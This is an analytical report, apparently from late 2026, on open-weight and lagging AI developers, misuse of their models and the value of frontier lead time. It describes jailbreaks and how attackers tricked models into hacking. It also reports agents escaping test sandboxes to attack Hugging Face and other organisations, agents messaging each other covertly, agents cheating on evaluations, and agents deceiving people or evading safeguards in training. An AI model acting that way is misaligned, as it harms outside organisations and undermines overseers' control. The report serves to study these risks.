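There is less evidence about followers that keep their weights private, partly because testers can't run those models on their own machines. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August. The non-profit Far.ai later found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. This is worrying because Booz Allen ranked Grok 4.5 second among the models it tested for hacking ability. But Far.ai also found hundreds in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the weakness is not unique to followers, and xAI can at least patch its model.

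Meta went from publishing the weights of its best models to keeping them closed, as with Muse Spark in 2026. This gave it control over filters, monitoring and access that it never had with Llama 3.1, though it doesn't follow that Meta uses that control well.

The best-known independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI. Its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta got Ds, and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek got Fs. The ranking fits the claim that followers are less careful than leaders. However, the index gives a lot of weight to published policies and voluntary disclosure, which are less common among Chinese companies. A company can also write good policies without following them. The grades also came a year before GLM-5.3.

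### Signs of restraint since August 2026

Z.ai announced on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. It contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

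Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights, which helped any that repaired them in time. But two weeks is a very short time to repair widely used software. The extra time also did not produce strong safeguards, since Anthropic and Irregular both published their results after the delay.

Other developers went further that autumn. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent, the company behind WeChat, reduced the hacking functions of its model Hy4 before releasing it in November. There are no public figures for how much this reduced Hy4's hacking ability. Moonshot made similar changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still beat every other open model on Artificial Analysis's hacking benchmarks.

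Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Withholding the weights is the most effective of these steps, because Alibaba can still filter, monitor and withdraw the model, but the step is not clearly new. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) noted that Alibaba's largest model, Qwen3-Max, was already closed in 2025, when its smaller models were among the world's most popular open models.

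DeepSeek is not among the companies that Ding and Anderson credit with reducing or withholding anything. It may have taken precautions that nobody reported. But its models are popular with both hackers and ordinary users, so its absence matters more than a minor developer's would.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published a proposal, drafted with the science ministry, to add 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would ban 14 of these exports and require licences for the other 26. The ministries allowed a month for comments, but a registration rule took effect at once. Until the final list is in force, exporters must register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent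 for this rule in earlier revisions and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

AI accounts for 23 of the 40 entries in China's draft export controls. The draft would ban exports of certain attack tools and restrict exports of core technology, including weights, for some leading models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restriction would apply to models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and were trained on "important data", or to models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

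Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are both above the size threshold, but the draft may have little effect on open releases. It exempts open-source technology that is already public, and the government promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. A new model is not public before its release, so its developer might need one of these licences to publish it. If the government granted them automatically, it would gain a record of releases without stopping any.

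The rules for hosted models could matter more. Running a covered model abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company that ran it on its own overseas machines could qualify for an automatic licence. That would favour arrangements that let the developer keep control of the model and watch for misuse. It is less clear how officials will treat a file that anyone in the world can download. ChinaTalk points out that "export" is harder to define for an AI model than for a physical product such as gallium.

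The draft had not stopped large open releases by early November. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November, 20 days after the announcement. That month, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards, and one of its officials said the country intended to build security measures into AI development.

### Safety, the state or business

Ding and Anderson present the companies' restraint as following the export proposal and other government signals. The dates only partly fit this account. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 two months before the ministries published their draft. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft, but filtering training data and then training a model on it takes much longer. Unless Moonshot had advance notice, it must have decided to filter before it saw the proposal. Government pressure could still have played a part, because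 companies that depend on official goodwill often act before a rule exists.

Some people inside these companies express concern about the danger itself. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, said in November that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach the point where they could do harm. Moonshot's filtering is better evidence of concern than public statements like this, which require no sacrifice. By its own account, the company gave up nearly ten points on a test where a higher score would have impressed some customers.

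Business reasons can explain much of the rest. Alibaba can charge for a model that nobody else can host, so withholding the weights would make sense even if the model were harmless. Chinese developers have given up revenue to win users and trust through open models, as ChinaTalk notes. A company with enough users has less need to do this.

Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI puts its market value in July at $65 billion, against 2025 revenue of only $105 million. It has to grow very quickly to justify that valuation, and it already sells its models through American cloud companies. A serious attack using GLM-5.3 could give the US government a reason to ban Z.ai's models.

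Beijing's motives are mixed too. The commerce ministry said the controls would keep AI safe and under human control, and it warned of attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, thinks China increasingly sees its models' hacking ability as a strategic asset. If he is right, the government might keep dangerous models from foreigners while using them itself. This would lower the risk from criminals who rely on downloads, but not the risk from the state.

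All the reported reductions concern hacking, which is also the danger the commerce ministry named. There are no reports that these companies removed dangerous biology from their 2026 models, even though filtering works better there and does less harm to a model's usefulness. Developers worried mainly about catastrophe would have had good reason to start with biology. But hacking ability had just jumped, and companies may simply have dealt with the danger they could measure. State pressure and business interests probably explain more of the change than concern for safety does, though Moonshot is the most likely exception.

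### Whether the least careful actor has changed

DeepSeek was the strongest candidate for the least careful large developer in 2025, at least for misuse. Its most secure model complied with nearly every malicious request after a simple jailbreak, and anyone could download it. The models' lower ability limited the danger. In CAISI's tests, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

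By September 2026 Z.ai fit the role better. GLM-5.3 refused openly malicious requests more reliably than DeepSeek's models had a year earlier, but it could do far more for someone who got past the refusals. In November Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, an open model that was better at hacking, so Moonshot may have released the more dangerous product even though it took the more serious precaution. K3.1 Pro lacks GLM-5.3's refusals, but that matters little to a determined attacker, who can remove them. DeepSeek is still a candidate if the concern is attacks on websites, because its V4.1 Flash beat both GLM-5.3 and the closed models at these in A Security's test.

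For hacking, the role of least careful actor has passed between Chinese open releasers within a few months, mainly because their models improved at different times. Nobody can say with any confidence who holds it for biology. CAISI found that other Chinese models answered sensitive questions more readily than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which suggests that it isn't Z.ai, but CAISI did not test whether the answers were correct, and only correct answers are dangerous.

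## Which developers' models have caused harm so far

The record of actual harm gives mixed support to the claim that lagging developers and open-weight releasers are the least careful actors in AI. This record is a more direct test than weak safeguards, which show only that a model could help someone do harm. Open models were used in many of the known cases of misuse, but the worst incidents of AI agents acting without permission involved frontier developers' models.

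### Hacking with open and closed models

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that an espionage group linked to China had used AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) says the agents ran mostly on DeepSeek and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important points, while the agents worked out which commands to run.

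CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), it also told CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but that figure includes intrusions in which it had only moderate confidence. The main change was that the agents made the attacks faster. A CrowdStrike executive said they could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a hacker working by hand typically issues up to 40.

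The campaign fits the claim well, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and its models had refused very little in CAISI's 2025 tests. But it isn't publicly known whether the group ran the model on its own machines or through an online service. If it used DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek could have spotted the attacks and closed the account. The failure would then be in how DeepSeek ran its service, and publishing the weights would have mattered much less.

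The attackers might have managed with another model. The attack harness they used, ARTEX, can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, so publishing an attack harness is about as hard to reverse as publishing weights.

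Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese company TeamT5, says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", while Western models take much more effort to get around. This is close to the weakest-link case, though price matters too. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run. The open model that is most dangerous in a laboratory test may therefore do less harm than a cheaper one.

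TeamT5 also says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, though other changes over the same period could explain part of the increase. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from its services, which gives Chinese hackers a reason to use Chinese models whatever the safeguards, and criminals elsewhere may choose differently.

Closed models have also been misused. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations that September. Exame's *Hackers chineses usam DeepSeek para escalar ataques cibernéticos, diz pesquisa* (2026) says the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that the hackers tricked Claude into taking part. Another group later used Claude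 Code inside a Taiwanese technology company by posing as an engineer doing legitimate security tests. The security firm CyCraft found that a seller of hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

The campaign that ran on Claude came 13 months before the one that ran mostly on DeepSeek. Perhaps attackers needed a frontier model in 2025 and could do similar work with a cheaper open model a year later, as the argument about lags predicts. But two campaigns by hackers using different software are far too little evidence to establish this.

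People directed all of these attacks, and Google's threat researchers say they have seen no evidence yet of attackers running fully autonomous campaigns. The damage was mostly espionage. The attacks show that attackers use weakly guarded models when they can, but whether this could lead to a catastrophe is still open to argument.

### Abuse images

The harm most clearly due to open weights is the creation of synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. A closed service could block requests for it.

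The abuse of image models is strong evidence for part of the claim, because people have taken published models, removed whatever protection they had, and used them for serious crimes. But this harm comes from many offenders acting separately, so the total depends on how many there are. A catastrophe that one person could cause needs only one capable offender, and this abuse is weak evidence about how likely that is.

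### Biological weapons

The best public evidence for biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with laboratory work. On the main outcome, people who had the models did not differ significantly from those who did not.

This is somewhat reassuring about those models and those people, but a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect on a difficult task. With groups of equal size and a 5% success rate without AI, the trial would fail to detect a doubling to 10% about four times in five. Most novices would still fail after such a doubling, but it would matter a great deal across many would-be attackers.

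The trial also didn't test later models. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored higher on Epoch AI's general index than the best closed models of mid-2025, and much stronger open models have come out since. The trial didn't include people with some training in biology, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and may gain more from its help. And because it compared people with and without AI, it can't show whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones. To test that, researchers would need to give one group a closed model with its safeguards on and another group an open model with its refusals removed.

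### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known act by AI agents happened during a test at OpenAI, a frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and keys for its production systems.

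The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while looking for ways to pass the test, which included 198 problems that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, then shared their discoveries and divided up the work. Many continued the attack after they had the right answer because they wrongly concluded that OpenAI's marking software would require more. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

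OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. It says those safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe. It had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to the same kind of hacking test but decided they didn't need to stop it. Agents caused an outage in early July, and OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests. It did not detect the renewed activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

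Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On loss of control, OpenAI fitted the description of the least careful actor that month better than any known lagging developer. Its agents were among the most capable in the world, and its precautions were too weak for what they could do. The weights were private and no lagging developer was involved, so better safeguards at Moonshot or DeepSeek would have made no difference.

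Keeping the weights private did help afterwards. OpenAI could quarantine the research model and delay further training.

### Other agents that reached outsiders

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the attack as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Later that month Anthropic disclosed the three breaches by its models. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) also names Meta as a developer whose models escaped a test and hacked real companies. In September the Australian government said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

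There was also an incident at Britain's AISI. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. So agents can take unsanctioned action even when a government body that specialises in AI safety is running them. The precautions of whoever runs an agent matter as well as the developer's, and anyone could run an open model.

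### Kimi K3's escape

The nearest Chinese counterpart is much milder. In August 2026 an American company, Frontier Security, said that Kimi K3 had reached the internet during a test of its defensive skills. The model found that it could connect to GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's files and looked up the answers, but it did not attack anyone.

Kimi K3 reached GitHub during a cybersecurity test that Frontier Security ran using free software published by AISI. A mistake in the network settings had left the connection open. Several reports wrongly said that the model had escaped from a British government test environment. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, quotes AISI as calling Frontier Security's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and saying that users are responsible for configuring the software.

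Kimi K3 behaved less harmfully than OpenAI's agents, but one test isn't enough to establish why. It may have been more restrained, or less capable of breaking into anything. CAISI and its British counterpart had found it well behind the best closed models at hacking. It also had little reason to attack anyone, since the answers were on a public website.

Yaron Singer, chief executive of Frontier Security, thinks the case is still worrying because the model is already public. Anyone could download Kimi K3, the model that took the shortcut, whereas the American incidents involved unreleased models or ones whose safeguards testers had reduced. He has a fair point about who might encounter this behaviour, but looking up answers through an open connection is much less serious than breaking into a company, and some of the American agents did both.

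### Reuters' review of Chinese agents

Reuters looked for similar cases more systematically in September 2026, examining over 200 documents and interviewing a dozen experts and people familiar with China's AI industry. According to its review, carried in The Straits Times as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, Reuters identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents powered by Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. It found no evidence that any had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Kimi K3 had reached GitHub the month before through a connection that testers had left open, so Reuters presumably did not count that as an escape.

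Most of the cases were experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures. In one, agents bid for a simulated contract after learning what their product could do. Agents running on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions, but American models gave similar results. This is evidence that agents lie when lying helps them win, but not that Chinese models are worse.

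Two cases happened during real training. An Alibaba-linked agent called ROME connected to an outside machine without being told to and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, until security systems stopped it. DeepSeek said agents in its training system had tried to forge users' requests and get around safeguards, so it tightened access controls. Both cases resemble the early stages of OpenAI's problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, called them the same warning signs in less capable systems. Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they had incidents like the American ones.

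### What the count of incidents can show

Frontier developers' agents broke into real organisations, and Meta is the only lagging developer whose agent is known to have done so. On loss of control, this record appears to count heavily against the claim that lagging developers and open-weight releasers are the least careful. But the number of recorded incidents depends on how much agents are used, how often they cause harm, and how many incidents become public.

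Suppose a frontier developer runs ten times as many hours of agent work as a follower. Both developers' agents are equally likely to attack an outsider in any given hour, but 80% of the frontier developer's incidents become public and only 20% of the follower's do. On average, the frontier developer will then have 40 times as many public incidents. If it has four, the follower's expected number is 0.1, which means the follower has a 90% chance of having no public incidents. Even if the follower's agents were ten times as likely to attack in any given hour, that chance would be 37%.

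A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a follower is careful, but the frontier developers' incidents are still real. After correcting for disclosure, the frontier developer in the example has caused five incidents on average, and the follower has caused half of one. The frontier developer is no more careless per hour, but it adds ten times as much risk. Heavy use of very capable agents is part of what makes a company dangerous, so an estimate of where the risk comes from today should not correct for it. That correction matters for predicting what will happen when followers run equally capable agents on the same scale.

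Disclosure probably differs between countries. Reuters notes that Chinese companies face less public scrutiny and fewer warnings from their own employees. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had incidents like OpenAI's, since they might not be reported. An attack on an outside company is harder to hide than a problem in training, because the victim may notice. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, and OpenAI's investigation later linked it to agents from OpenAI's own tests. If the developer were less forthcoming, the victim might never find out that the attacker was an escaped agent.

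American disclosure is also limited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis of only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the warnings that OpenAI missed came before then.

Records of misuse have the opposite bias and probably understate the share that involves open models, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic could report the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers' requests went through its own service. When attackers use a downloaded model, investigators can usually identify it only from what the attackers leave behind. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts, TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs, and the evidence about ChatGPT came from screenshots on a public shared drive. More careful attackers would leave less. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic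 data on the criminal use of AI-generated content remain limited, even where the harm is well documented.

### Data that would allow a fair comparison

A fair comparison of developers' agents would require each developer to report the incidents its agents caused, how many hours they ran, what they could access and which safeguards were off. Developers would also need to report attempted breaches that their security systems stopped, because serious breaches are too rare to give a reliable rate. An outside body would need access to the logs, because otherwise developers that reported honestly would look more dangerous than those that didn't.

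Testers could also run many models in the same environment, with the same weakness left in it on purpose. If Kimi K3 and an OpenAI model each had several hundred attempts, the testers could count how often each one broke out and record what it did next. AISI already does something similar, and found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least some of the time. Such a test should include runs with a model's released safeguards and runs without them, since the American incidents mostly happened with safeguards reduced.

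For misuse, investigators would need to record which model an attacker used, whether it was a downloaded copy or a service, and whether anyone had modified it. They would have to do this for a random sample of all attacks, including ones with no obvious sign of AI. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in most of October, but some of the rise may be due to investigators learning what to look for. Even a perfect count would not show how much harm a particular release had added. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same groups of attackers before and after they got a new model, and compare them with groups that kept using the old one.

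Existing registers of AI incidents are too unreliable to show which developers' models have caused harm. The OECD's register includes automatically generated summaries, and its entry *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) wrongly places Frontier Security's test in Britain. Anyone who counted incidents from such summaries could attribute a private company's mistake to a British government institute. The count would also miss any incident that a developer kept quiet.

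## Whether a lead of a few months gives enough protection

Even if followers take no care at all, they get equally capable systems later than leaders do. Each danger therefore appears first in a closed model, which its developer can watch, restrict or switch off. Everyone else has some months to prepare before anybody can download an equally dangerous model. This is the strongest reply to the claim about the least careful actor.

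### Alexander's case for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open model, and he expects the gap to stay that size. He says nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably safe, so the big companies have no solution to AI takeover that hobbyists could ruin. If the companies did find one, he argues, their systems would have six months to warn people, prepare and plan, and would probably keep the advantage afterwards.

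Misuse worries Alexander more, but he opposes putting political effort into a ban now. He thinks people hate preparing for disasters and overreact once one has begun, so campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for a first, small disaster would be too late. Takeover meets that condition, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks campaigners can wait on hacking, because governments would step in after some billions of dollars of damage, and on bioterrorism for a similar reason. Most bioterrorists kill nobody, and he expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to set off a ban.

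Alexander himself raises the best objection, that attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt one between the time AI makes attacks twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took five months and a noticeable attack came every two years on average, the chance of no attack in that time would be about 15%. With two-month doublings, it would be about 47%. He also expects AI to make attacks more frequent, which would lower both figures.

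Alexander pays less attention to the fact that a ban after the first deaths could not recall the copies people already had. He is somewhat reassured because he thinks people with open weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a frontier developer could. That limit applies to training a better general model, but much less to adding attack software.

### Greenblatt on takeover and weapons

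The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would tolerate much greater harm. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he considers open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that releasing them would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. One extra pandemic of that size every 300 years would cause the same average number of deaths per year.

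Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of such releases probably outweigh the harms, because he is most worried about AI takeover. Open models let researchers outside the companies study safety, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, a year of open release would offset the deaths it caused if it reduced expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

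An equally small increase would reverse the conclusion, and nobody can measure effects that small. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models may also help outsiders advance AI in general, which he thinks is probably bad. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, publishing only small models would keep most of the benefit and delay the danger.

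He expects open release to become harmful once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Releasing models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons would probably be harmful too. Even for less capable models, he doesn't campaign for release, and he would call it "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial body had made the decision.

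Greenblatt's argument hardly depends on the lag. Alexander's argument about takeover depends on it completely, because it requires someone to use the six months.

### Whether anyone would act on a warning

Critics who worry about loss of control in open models doubt that anyone would use a lead of a few months to prevent a dangerous release. They point out that a frontier developer that sees something alarming would first have to report it, although companies have become more secretive and may promise little about models still in development. Other people would then have to agree that it is alarming, and there is no accepted standard for what counts as serious evidence that a system is escaping control. Finally, every other developer would have to hold back its weights, since one release gives the capability to everyone.

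If a developer won't hold back, governments have to stop it. A ban would need to cover the whole world, and rival powers would have less than a year to agree on it. They would also have to deal with leaked copies, which could require penalties and surveillance that few people would accept. The critics conclude that no one has a plan for open models that could escape control.

Adler (2025), who once led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, argues in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* that when a new frontier model appears, similar ones will follow within months. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Adler took this as a warning that other developers would soon have similar models. Because precautions were voluntary, he expected some of those developers to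 take fewer, and he thought the world wasn't ready.

Events in 2026 partly support the critics. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet. The public first heard of the attack on Hugging Face seven weeks later, from Hugging Face itself. But lagging developers did respond to the growth in hacking ability. Moonshot and Tencent reduced this ability in their next open models, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, though for only two weeks.

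### The preparation window

The *preparation window* is the time defenders have between learning of a capability at the frontier and its becoming available without safeguards. Suppose that fixing a weakness takes D months, that open models reach the capability L months after the closed model's public release, and that defenders get access e months before that release. The window is then L + e months, and anyone with a downloaded model can exploit the weakness for

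exposed time = max(0, D − L − e)

where max means the larger of the two values, so that the result is never negative. With D = 12, L = 5 and e = 2, the exposed time is five months.

| Change to the example | Exposed time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| Open models lag by seven months instead of five | 3 months |
| Defenders get access six months early instead of two | 1 month |
| Repair takes six months instead of twelve | 0 |
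| The defender gets no early access | 7 months |
| Nobody acts for the first three months | 8 months |

The last row illustrates the critics' argument with numbers, because the time to prepare runs out while people ignore a warning. The measured lag in hacking has also fallen, and AISI warned that this left defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Based on the midpoints of AISI's old and new ranges, they lost two and a half months.

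The formula overstates the protection in two ways. It assumes that the closed model's safeguards hold during the window, but an attacker who gets past them doesn't have to wait for an open model. It also treats D as a single number, although repair times vary. Suppose repairs take six months on average, and each unfinished repair has the same chance of being completed every month. About 31% of the weaknesses would still be open when the open model arrived after a seven-month window, which the formula counts as sufficient, and these would take another six months on average to fix.

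### Mythos Preview's head start

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to create time to prepare by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to repair important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said abilities like the model's would soon spread, potentially to developers not committed to deploying them safely. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2* lists the terms: access for the launch partners and over 40 other organisations, $100 million in free credits, and no plan for a wide release.

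The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies can fix flaws in code they own without waiting for anyone else.

Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. Anthropic keeps a public count. Coopersmith (2026) quoted it in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

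| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to have a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some were probably mistaken and need no patch, because Anthropic sent many reports without an independent check. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. Still, D appears to be well over five months for much of this software. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average could only include flaws already patched, so it left out the slow ones.

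*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the count of 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products, so both understate what the head start achieved.

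One estimate of the effect on partners comes from a paper, summarized by Mediafax, on 13 large American firms that had Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms would predict, but only about 40% more than a comparison with 26 large firms outside China would predict. Anthropic chose the partners, and the paper counted disclosures, not repairs. It also found that independent bug hunters moved from the partners' software to other companies', which may have helped firms without access.

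### Why repairs are slow

People have to confirm a flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70. In a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 had only one or two maintainers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

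Wrong or trivial reports add to the load. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor and have yet to decide on nine. Governments and companies have begun to help. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting and repair of flaws, and industry groups announced at least five projects with similar aims.

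A fix can also help attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish a change to the code before the update reaches users, and the change shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. The model didn't have to discover these flaws, so a longer lag in open-weight models' ability to find flaws would not have protected Firefox's users, but shipping updates sooner would have.

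### How close open models had come by November

For some flaws, the head start was incomplete from the beginning. In April the security company AISLE showed eight models the piece of code that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight found the flaw, including OpenAI's small open-weight gpt-oss-20b. But AISLE had already picked out the code for them, and searching a whole operating system and then building a working attack is much harder.

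Open models narrowed the gap in generating exploits, the harder skill, over the summer. In July Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at this. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and in Anthropic's test it produced working attacks nearly as often as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's lead on this skill had lasted less than five months. Anthropic had written in June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

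*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses broader tests and finds a longer window. Under either estimate, many open-source projects did not fix their flaws in time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's ledger on 8 September and found 202 fixed flaws among 2,736 entries. Even if the true number of fixes was several times higher, most of the flaws were still open about ten days after the weights came out.

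The damage so far seems smaller than those numbers would suggest. By November, VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it might also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws most useful to attackers first, or that some attacks went unnoticed. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of critical disclosures known as "Black October". He thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working, but expected the surge in flaws to take a long time to level off.

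The head start therefore gave real protection to firms that could repair their own code, but much less to volunteer projects and the people who rely on them.

### Defenders who use open models

Project Glasswing also left most defenders out. About 200 organisations had access or were due to get it by June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. The rest could install their suppliers' patches and use weaker public models, but couldn't search their own systems with the strongest model. An open model may be the first highly capable one they can use freely, and attackers get it on the same day.

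Defenders have already made good use of open models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the live networks of government agencies, banks and airlines.

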